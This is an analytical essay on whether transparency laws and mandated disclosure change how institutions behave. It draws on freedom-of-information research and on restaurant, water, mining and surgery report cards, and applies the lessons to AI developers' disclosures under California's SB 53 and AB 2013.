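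The complaint covers several kinds of damage. Robert Hazell of University College London, who studied the British act with Ben Worthy and others, distinguished them in a meeting with Lord Burns, who headed an official review of the law. The *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015) lists less thorough advice from officials, less frank ministerial discussions and poorer written records. One can occur without the others. For example, a minister could receive blunt advice in person while the file contains only a bland summary. The government would then decide just as well, but nobody could later establish the reasons for its decision.

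In interviews with 100 people for a study of central government, and with 20 more for a project on policymaking, Hazell's team asked whether the UK's Freedom of Information Act had a chilling effect, making officials less frank in their advice and records. Ministers strongly believed that the act had this effect. But according to *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, an article from the London law firm Kingsley Napley, the team concluded from interviews across central and local government that the act had not harmed the quality of advice. The team added that written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself.

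Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, goes further in the law's defense. He writes that, if anything, it made civil servants more serious about keeping records, because they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. He also notes that departments' use of the two exemptions that protect policymaking and frank advice has not jumped. This second point is weaker than it looks, because officials don't need an exemption for advice they never write down. If the law severely discouraged written advice, use of the exemptions could stay flat or even fall.

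*In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, describes how staff at Canada's National Archives compared government records from before and after the country's access law took effect in 1983. They sampled seven areas of government, looking at the volume of records, how comprehensive they were, how well they documented the course of events and how well the institution controlled them. The archivists expected the records to have worsened, but those of central agencies such as the Treasury Board Secretariat had apparently improved, because these agencies need a detailed record of past decisions to do their work. A government task force, relying partly on this study, concluded there was no evidence that the law had affected how public servants created or managed information.

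In May 1989, the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with policy on blood and blood products, voted unanimously to destroy the audio recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings. According to its minutes, it did this to keep the records from being released under Canada's access-to-information law. The decision came to light six years later at a public inquiry into the blood system.

Similar evidence from the UK mostly concerns politicians. An inquiry into a failed renewable-heating subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate information requests. During the Covid pandemic, governments across the UK did much of their business on WhatsApp. Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, told colleagues he was deleting a group's messages because "they can be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director described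 deleting messages as a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone mentioned freedom of information.

Officials who use private messaging are not always trying to avoid information requests. Britain's information commissioner reported in 2022 that ministers and staff at the health department used private channels extensively, and that the practice was common across much of government, but did not conclude that they were trying to avoid the law. A message on a private phone is hard to find under an information request whatever the sender intended. Software that people adopted for convenience can therefore make the official record less complete without anyone becoming more secretive.

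Researchers cannot count the missing records, in large part because a conversation that nobody wrote down leaves no gap in the file. The Canadian archivists could examine only records that departments had transferred to the archives, a small share of the total, so they would have missed anything officials had destroyed or never filed. They also listed new technology, staff cuts and the lack of documentation standards as possible reasons for a thinner file. In interviews, ministers who dislike the law have a reason to exaggerate the harm, and officials have a reason to deny breaking the rules. Public inquiries can recover deleted messages, but governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the findings may not be typical.

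The evidence therefore rules out a general collapse of record-keeping, but not smaller losses. Those losses seem most likely where they matter most, when senior people discuss something controversial. Routine administration depends on good files, and the people who do it have little to gain by leaving things out. By analogy, an AI company would probably keep the test logs its engineers need every day, but its executives might move an argument about delaying a release to a phone call. Even before any AI law, companies had reason to be careful about what they wrote down, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand their internal documents.

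### When the deliberation itself becomes public

Measuring a change in candor directly requires a full record of what people said both when they thought they were speaking privately and when they knew they were not. The US central bank accidentally created such a record. Its interest-rate committee taped its meetings to help staff prepare the minutes, and members believed that nobody kept a verbatim record. In 1993 the public learned that transcripts had survived, and the bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

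*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software that identifies the topics of a text to compare the committee's discussions before and after its 1993 decision to publish transcripts. It made a difference-in-differences comparison between newer members and veterans, because newer members had more of a reputation to build and publication should have affected them more. After 1993, newer members came better prepared and brought more data to the discussion of the economy. In the discussion of interest rates, they conformed more, keeping closer to the themes of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The paper also measured how much members influenced what others later talked about, and the results suggested that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

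That is the best evidence of a chilling effect in this literature, and it comes from people who knew they were being recorded and could not avoid it by, for example, moving their vote to WhatsApp. But the committee was a small group of experts whose words would stay secret for five years, by which time most of the immediate political danger would have passed. Faster publication might have produced more conformity.

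Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, randomly selected members of Vietnam's National Assembly and publicized their performance in sessions where delegates question ministers. On average, the publicity had no detectable effect on the delegates' performance. But the selected delegates who were most exposed, because more people in their provinces used the internet, took part less and were less likely to be reelected. In a one-party state, a delegate who becomes known for asking awkward questions has more to fear from the party than to gain from voters.

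Publicity had the opposite effect in Delhi, where voters can remove their representatives. In 2010, Banerjee and colleagues told randomly chosen city councilors that a leading newspaper would publish report cards on them before the next election, using data obtained under India's information law. According to Fisman and colleagues' summary of the study, the warning improved the councilors' performance.

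Publicity made people attend to whoever could reward or punish them. For an AI company's staff, that is mainly their employer. Publishing the names and views of individual safety researchers might therefore make them more careful to agree with management, much as newer committee members moved closer to Greenspan's position. California's SB 53 doesn't go that far, since it requires summaries of risk assessments but not minutes of the meetings at which managers decide to release a model.

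### Whether agencies answer

None of these effects can occur if agencies ignore requests. To test whether agencies respond, Selin and Butcher sent the same request to 248 state agencies responsible for agriculture, budgets, commerce, education, and health and human services across all 50 states. They asked only for basic information about how each agency was organized, which was unlikely to embarrass anyone.

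Responses varied widely, even among agencies in the same state. Compliance had little correlation with the strictness of the state's law or with the state's general culture of openness. It was more closely related to the agency's function and leadership. Agencies with elected leaders were more likely to answer than those under political appointees, perhaps because elected leaders have more to lose by annoying the public. The paper describes the experiment as exploratory, and states did not choose at random which agencies would have elected heads.

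A legal right to information can make officials more likely to answer requests, although the American results suggest that the details of that right matter less. In a British experiment, Worthy, John and Vannoni asked 4,300 parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, for an organization chart. Half the requests invoked the Freedom of Information Act and the other half stated that they did not. The councils were significantly more likely to answer when the request cited the act, according to a case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research.

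Harmless requests may make agencies look more open than they are. Fisman and colleagues studied real requests, starting with 99,396 that people filed between 2010 and 2024 through MuckRock, a website that sends requests to agencies and tracks the replies. Users often send the same text to many agencies at once, so the researchers could compare what happened to nearly identical requests from the same person in different places, some of which had an election coming up.

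About 37% of requests failed, meaning that the agency rejected them or took so long that any documents would come out only after the election. On average, an approaching election did not change this rate. In the quarter of states with the most corruption convictions, however, the rate rose by 11.1 percentage points, or 30% of the base rate, for requests filed before an election, when the information could have affected voters' choice. Agencies in these states were also more likely to reject requests in general. In the other states, the failure rate fell slightly before an election, if it changed at all.

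In Chicago, for example, journalists asked in January 2015, a month before a mayoral election, for police records on the killing of Laquan McDonald, a 17-year-old whom an officer had shot. The police department refused, citing a continuing investigation, and the city released the material only in November, after a court fight. More than 3,000 internal emails later showed that the mayor's office and city lawyers had coordinated to withhold it until after the vote.

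Fisman and colleagues also found that rejection rates were almost unrelated to a standard score of how strong each state's law is on paper. Cordis and Warren used the same kind of score to identify states that strengthened their laws. This makes Cordis and Warren's result harder to explain, because a law that does not produce more answers should not deter much corruption. Both findings can still be true, because Cordis and Warren followed states as their laws changed, while Fisman and colleagues compared different states with one another. A state with a long habit of secrecy might pass a strong law and still end up less open than its neighbors.

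Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025), in *Dark deserts*, found that states with fewer newspapers relative to their size tended to comply worse with public-records laws, as did states whose press associations were financially weak. The data cannot show that losing newspapers causes the secrecy, but the pattern is consistent with the findings of Costa and of Cordis and Warren. In all three studies, officials seem to disclose more where there are reporters to look for information.

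### What these laws reach in AI

Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies. A journalist can ask a welfare department which software it uses to flag suspected fraud, what it paid and whether anyone tested the software for errors, although the department may withhold details as a vendor's trade secrets. The laws also cover officials' own use of AI. In Britain, a 2025 request revealed the policy advice that a minister had been getting from ChatGPT. California separately requires its Department of Technology to compile an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, which helps requesters identify systems to ask about.

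The private files of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are out of reach. A company's document becomes a public record only if it passes into a public body's hands, and SB 53 closes that route for the most sensitive material. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services
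- reports of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally
- reports by employees under the law's whistleblower protections

The legislature explained that publishing details from these documents could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a serious reason, since an incident report might describe a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. But the exemption applies to each report as a whole, so the state does not have to release even the harmless parts. It also appears to cover incident reports from members of the public, who use the same channel.

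A records request would also not turn up the unredacted version of a published framework, because the developer keeps it and does not have to file it with the state. The exemption doesn't mention other records that the law may generate, such as a developer's letter proposing its own schedule for submitting risk summaries, or the state's correspondence about a late filing, so someone could request those, subject to the ordinary exemptions. They might show whether the state was pursuing missing reports, even if the reports themselves remained secret.

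Officials can pass the exempt incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public will get only yearly anonymized summaries of the incidents and, from the attorney general, a similar summary of the employees' reports. These summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Confidentiality may make the reports more candid. A developer has less reason to have lawyers remove detail from its account of an incident if it knows the account will not appear in a newspaper, though the attorney general can still use the report against it. But confidentiality also means that no outsider can ask a question that an official is legally required to answer, as the applicants in Delhi could. Journalists and researchers must rely on what developers choose to publish, which can be vague,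 and on what employees are willing to tell them.

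## When public reporting has made firms improve

AI companies depend on customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere, so a published report can put pressure on managers through sales or the share price even if no regulator acts. Researchers have studied this effect in restaurants, water suppliers, mines and hospitals. Some of these organizations seem to have improved when their records became public, but in one case patients ended up worse off.

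Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, give the standard account of how such reporting works, which they call the "action cycle". The government makes firms publish particular facts in a standard format. Customers have to see the information, understand it and let it affect what they choose. The firm then has to notice that customers are choosing differently and respond by reducing the risk rather than just cutting its prices. Rating services, journalists and campaign groups can help by turning technical data into something people can use.

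*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analyzed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Sometimes, though, firms act before anyone responds to the information. Some chemical companies that had to disclose toxic pollution reduced it before the public or the press had reacted, presumably because managers expected a reaction.

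Weil and colleagues also consider disclosure a poor choice if experts have not agreed on a measure, if nobody can explain the risk clearly, or if the responsible agency cannot oversee the system. Safety standards may work better in those cases, and an outright ban may be better still for a hazard such as mercury in food. Frontier AI comes close to meeting these conditions, since the science of testing models for severe risks is still immature.

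### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had long scored every restaurant out of 100, but customers had no easy way to see the result. From January 1998, restaurants that scored 90 or more got an A, those in the 80s a B and those in the 70s a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score.

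Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received a hygiene grade card before similar ones did. Cities within the county also made posting the cards compulsory on different dates. Compulsory posting raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for two changes in how inspectors calculated it.

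Customers evidently read the cards, which gave owners a reason to clean up. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue at A-grade restaurants was 5.7% higher than before, worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. B-grade restaurants gained less than 1%, and C-grade restaurants lost about 1%.

But inspectors might have become more generous once a point or two could cost an owner thousands of dollars. Jin and Leslie therefore looked for an outcome that inspectors did not control, and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. This finding became well known in research on disclosure. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, legal scholars who consider mandated disclosure a failure, once cited the restaurant cards as a simplification that worked. Nearly 30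 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* challenges the earlier finding that restaurant grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles, and shows that it does not hold up. The paper extends the hospital data from five years to 26 and finds that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history struck Southern California just before the original study period. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grades were introduced. The original method also produces the same apparent effect in the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading. The effect disappears when Los Angeles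 is compared with those counties using a corrected model.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have made food safer in nearby counties. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and Los Angeles inspectors needed months to reach the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, yet admissions fell across the region at once. The outbreak's main source appears to have been a single egg ranch, and the reforms that followed made eggs safer throughout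 the region.

The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not reexamine them. But without the hospital data, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Grading may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues explained in the working-paper version that hospital admissions for food poisoning depend so heavily on a few outbreaks that better research designs cannot detect even a substantial effect.

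A later result from New York City was more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Firestone and Hedberg in which the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, compared with the five years before. But the study compares one big city with the rest of its state, and that kind of comparison was misleading in Los Angeles.

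### Water reports and mine-safety filings

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to issue a yearly report on any contaminants they detected and any legal limits they broke, even though their customers, unlike restaurant diners, cannot easily switch. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to households. Smaller ones need only post a copy in a public place and provide it on request.

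*The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, uses this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had been breaking a drinking-water rule about once every two years. The mailing requirement reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Suppliers already had to report these violations to the state, so in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead doubt that compiling the reports taught managers anything new. Customers switching to bottled water would also have barely reduced sales, since people drink only a tiny share of the water they use at home. The most likely explanation is that managers expected angry customers to complain to local politicians, although the study did not test this directly. The violation counts also come from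 the suppliers' own monitoring, so less thorough testing could account for part of the fall in violations.

Mining is a similar case, but some of the measures come from outside the firms. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. It requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, to include their safety violations and deaths in those reports (SEC, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2011). They must also make a separate filing when the federal mine-safety agency issues certain serious orders, such as a warning of imminent danger.

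The Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already on the mine-safety agency's website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could estimate the effect of also putting them where investors would read them. They compared mines whose owners had to include the records with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from the Chicago Booth business school, where three of the researchers worked. Labor productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that companies spent time or staff on safety and didn't just improve their paperwork.

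Investors also reacted to the filings. When an imminent-danger order appeared in a financial filing and not just on the agency's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much. The typical share-price reaction to a safety problem was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The comparison is imperfect because publicly traded mining companies may have come under more pressure than private ones after Upper Big Branch even without the filings. But the citations are fairly reliable evidence, because government inspectors issued them and the researchers counted them per hour of inspection.

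Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that the law imposes costs on companies that file with the SEC but leaves out mines owned by other companies. A disclosure rule that works through investors can do little to change a company that has no public shareholders.

For AI, the water and mining studies suggest that where information appears can matter as much as whether it is public. A safety framework on a developer's website resembles the old mine-safety page, which was public but apparently read by few investors. A short record of incidents might have more effect than a longer report elsewhere if it appeared in a financial filing or in the documents a business receives before it buys access to a model.

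### Heart-surgery report cards

In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the results of coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. Supporters argued that patients could use them to find the best surgeons, and that the other surgeons would have to improve. Skeptics countered that surgeons could improve their rankings by turning away the sickest patients, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains.

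Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon declines the 20 riskier patients, the death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%, even though the surgeon is no more skillful. A report card can adjust for how ill patients are, but doctors may notice warning signs that the adjustment misses.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) examined national records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. It covered everyone at risk of heart surgery, including patients who never had an operation, so hospitals could not hide poor results by turning people away. According to a University of Bristol summary of the version published in 2003, hospitals performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the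 report cards did not cover. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, care used more resources and patients' health was worse, particularly among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

### How AI disclosures compare

Other report cards have had weaker effects in either direction. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which nursing-home ratings led patients to only minimally better homes, and another in which the effect of school grades on house prices faded over time. Four conditions help explain why some policies worked better than others, although nobody has tested them against one another.

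The most obvious feature of public reporting that has made firms improve is a single measure that people can compare. A letter grade takes a second to read, and a violation of a water standard means the same thing in every town. AI developers' frameworks and system cards are long documents that describe different tests in different ways. Because SB 53 lets developers choose their methods, even a careful reader of two frameworks may be unable to tell which company takes more care.

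A single overall grade would cause other problems. Phillip Leslie warned in an article from Stanford GSB (2005) that a grade for health insurers would mean different things to people who wanted low prices and people who wanted excellent care. Insurers might also change their practices to suit the grade, even if its criteria were wrong for their customers. An AI model has even more kinds of buyers and uses.

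The audience must also be able to switch or apply pressure. Businesses that use AI models can often change supplier, so they have more power than water customers, but they have less reason to use it. Diners avoid a C-grade restaurant because they might get sick themselves, whereas a company that uses a model to write software loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. Mining is the closest parallel, because investors reacted to dangers to other people. Some did so on principle, and socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly. Others may have feared the cost of an accident.

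Checking has to be cheap enough to happen regularly. Los Angeles charged restaurant owners $161 for an extra inspection, which it said was the marginal cost. Inspectors deducted a set number of points for each fault, such as cockroaches or badly washed cutlery. A serious test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists, time and access to the model, so few customers could run one.

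Finally, firms must not be able to improve the figure by choosing easier cases. A water supplier has to serve every house in town, but a surgeon can decline a patient, and an AI developer who picks which tests to run or report has similar freedom. The hospital study implies that regulators should judge developers on tests chosen by someone else and look for harm in areas the published results don't cover.

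The water, mining and restaurant policies also built on existing rules. Water suppliers had to meet legal limits, federal inspectors could cite mines, and Los Angeles could close a restaurant after two very low scores. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to such regulation, and their study cannot show whether disclosure would work alone. For frontier AI, lawmakers often ask for reports before anyone has set a minimum standard.

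### Whether people act on AI disclosures

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use information about AI quality if they had it. They asked 330 online participants to make 30 decisions, ten each about possible skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each correct answer earned a small payment.

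The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from outside testing, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too, just as a real product can do well on a benchmark and fail in ordinary use. A final group faced nine bad systems and saw both accuracy and the quality of the training data, which together identified the good one with certainty.

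Even an imperfect score should help. With six bad systems, choosing at random gives the right answer 45% of the time:

(0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 15%) = 45%

That is worse than the 55% the researchers expected people to manage alone. Six systems have high scores, four good and two bad, so choosing among those raises the figure to 65%:

(4/6 × 90%) + (2/6 × 15%) = 65%

With the scores, participants chose bad systems less often and got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores did not significantly change how often people used any AI system. Even participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time gave it only 57.7% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have.

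The experiment covers the part of the action cycle in which people understand and act on information, but not the firm's response, because prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated. Still, the design shows which sellers would gain from each rule. In the market with six bad systems out of ten, each system would get a tenth of the business if buyers chose at random. If buyers chose evenly among the six high scorers, each of those would get a sixth, including the two bad ones. Under full disclosure, each of the four good systems would get a quarter and the bad ones would get nothing. The seller of a bad system with a high score therefore has a reason to publish the score, and even to support a law that requires it, while opposing full disclosure.

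Good sellers would want to disclose more, but they could gain only so much because participants were reluctant to use even an excellent system. The conditions were also unusually simple. Participants saw one or two ratings, learned after each decision whether it was right, and cared only about their own earnings. A company comparing safety frameworks has much more to read and may never learn whether it chose well. If it chose badly, it may not bear the harm itself, as with the weapon in the earlier example.

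On August 29, 2023, Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to creative projects, began requiring creators to explain any use of AI in a public section of the project page. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the change. They used keywords to identify AI-related projects and compared them with all the others using difference-in-differences. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy. Afterward, funds raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%.

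These figures probably do not measure the effect of disclosure alone. About 15% of all projects contained an AI keyword, but only about 6% of projects after the policy carried an AI disclosure, so many projects in the AI group probably disclosed nothing. Public opinion of AI may also have worsened that year, or the quality of AI projects may have fallen, and either would produce a similar decline. Even so, the decline is so large that backers probably did not ignore AI disclosures.

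Projects did worse when they relied on AI for most of their output or when their disclosures were gushing, while specific and sincere-sounding disclosures reduced the loss. Wang and Liang then tested the wording in four online experiments with 318 people and analyzed the 266 who noticed the intended difference. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to pledge was 4.8 after a detailed disclosure and 3.2 after a vague one, and 4.6 after a calmer disclosure and 3.2 after an overexcited one. Readers of vague or overexcited text were more likely to suspect exaggerated claims about AI ("AI washing") and to doubt the creator's competence.

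Economists have often argued that disclosure should not need a mandate if buyers can verify it easily. The best sellers reveal their quality, the next best follow to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually buyers assume that any seller who stays silent is hiding poor quality. Results from Los Angeles offer some support for this, since restaurant hygiene scores rose by 3.9% even where posting was optional, though owners may have expected it to become compulsory. On Kickstarter, creators had a reason to conceal their use of AI, because backers seemed to penalize those who admitted it and could not easily tell those who hid it from those who had used none. Creators could avoid the penalty by using less AI or by not disclosing it, but Wang and Liang measured only what backers did, so their study does not show which option creators chose.

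A frontier developer could face the same problem with a bad test result. If one company reports that its safeguards failed and a rival offers only vague reassurance, customers may leave the more honest company. Requiring both to answer the same specific questions would reduce the risk of being honest, provided someone checked the answers. It would also leave less room for public relations. In the Kickstarter experiments, the researchers used ChatGPT to reword the disclosures, and a more detailed or calmer description made people more willing to pledge, even though the project was the same.

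## What AI companies leave out of their disclosures

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers of good products will disclose without a mandate, and that their rivals will then have to follow. This argument assumes that buyers notice what a seller leaves out and can check what it discloses, but people choosing an AI model can seldom do either.

### Why silence should count against a company

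Suppose five companies sell models worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer. Each company knows what its own model is worth, but buyers know only the range. A company can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $60, so the company with the $100 model does better by proving its quality. Buyers then know that the other four models are worth $50 on average, so the company with the $80 model discloses too. The average for the rest drops to $40 and then to $30, and each time the best company still silent gains by disclosing. Only the company with the $20 model stays silent, and buyers correctly infer what its model is worth.

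If disclosure costs $25, perhaps because rivals learn something from it, the two best companies still disclose and keep $75 and $55. The third would keep only $35 by disclosing, so it stays silent with the two worst. All three then sell at their average value of $40, including the worst company, whose model is worth $20.

Inattentive buyers have a similar effect even if disclosure is free. If half of them don't notice that a company is silent, they will still assume its model is worth $60. The company with the $40 model can then get $60 from those buyers and $30 from the attentive ones, who know that only the two worst companies are silent. That averages $45, which is more than the $40 it would get by disclosing. If nobody can check what companies claim, all five will claim their models are worth $100, buyers will ignore them, and the price will return to $60.

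A law can require all five companies to disclose, but it does little about the other problems if they can answer vaguely and nobody checks their answers.

### What companies disclosed without a law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their data, models and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

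Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised its indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather information on 6 of the 13 companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. Those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

Transparency scores fell by between 2 and 6 points each for Amazon, Anthropic and Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, so new entrants can't fully explain the overall decline. Tougher indicators might still have lowered these scores without any company becoming more secretive. The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less is therefore in individual items. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

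The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. The theory would predict this if most of their customers ignore missing disclosures.

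Users of free models don't seem to demand much either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can copy. All but two had a model card, and 376 had some safety information, but often this was only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. The more popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than the less popular ones. The researchers used a crude measure, counting keywords, but if users avoided thinly documented models, some relationship between popularity and documentation should have appeared.

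In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and scored each company on whether it had published evidence of meeting them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024.

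Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of the 16. But they had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. A company that scored zero could have excellent security or none. Another reason the theory fails here is that careless companies can use the same good excuse for silence as careful ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. They suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done, especially what they changed because of their promises.

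### What California's training-data law produced

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about the training data of generative AI released since 2022. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists twelve required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether any of the data is under copyright. The law requires a "high-level summary" but does not specify how detailed it must be.

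OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in less than 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the statute's items one by one. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston compared Anthropic's answers with the statute and with other public information. The table compares some of those answers with OpenAI's.

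| Required item | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, data from outside suppliers, labeling services, users who opted in, data made internally |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected, some is in the public domain | Some data may be protected, some is in the public domain |
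| Personal information | Some data may include it | Present "incidentally" in web data |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to system cards |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None |

A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's date of first use presumably refers only to the systems the law covers, because the company released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020.

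*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI, from Search and YouTube to its Gemini models. Google said more directly than OpenAI that some of its datasets include personal information. Like the others, it wrote that its data "may" include copyrighted material. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets.

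Johnston considers Anthropic's document possibly the best of the group but argues that it falls short of the law's minimum. The document's figure of "billions" of tokens is probably far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the period when it collected the data, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't give one. The document also doesn't specifically mention books, although Anthropic had hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning and had downloaded pirated copies of others. The pirated copies became public through a lawsuit, not a disclosure, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims.

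Some of these omissions may have an innocent explanation, but a reader can't tell from the document. A company may have downloaded books without training a released model on them, or a contractor may have done the scanning, which would make the scanned books data from an outside supplier.

Johnston also gave Claude the text of the statute and asked it to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company. Claude's drafts resembled Anthropic's disclosure and in places used almost the same phrases. Johnston takes this, along with the results of AI-detection software, as a sign that Claude wrote the original. More importantly, a disclosure contains almost no information about a company if a writer who knows nothing about the company's data can produce it.

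Anthropic has been more concrete in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, where it states that the software it uses to collect web pages obeys site owners' instructions and doesn't enter password-protected pages. It adds that site owners can easily see when the software has visited. They can therefore check at least part of this account against their own records, which nobody can do with a statement that data "may" include copyrighted work.

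### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. While suing, it also posted a disclosure, which Johnston found about as vague as OpenAI's.

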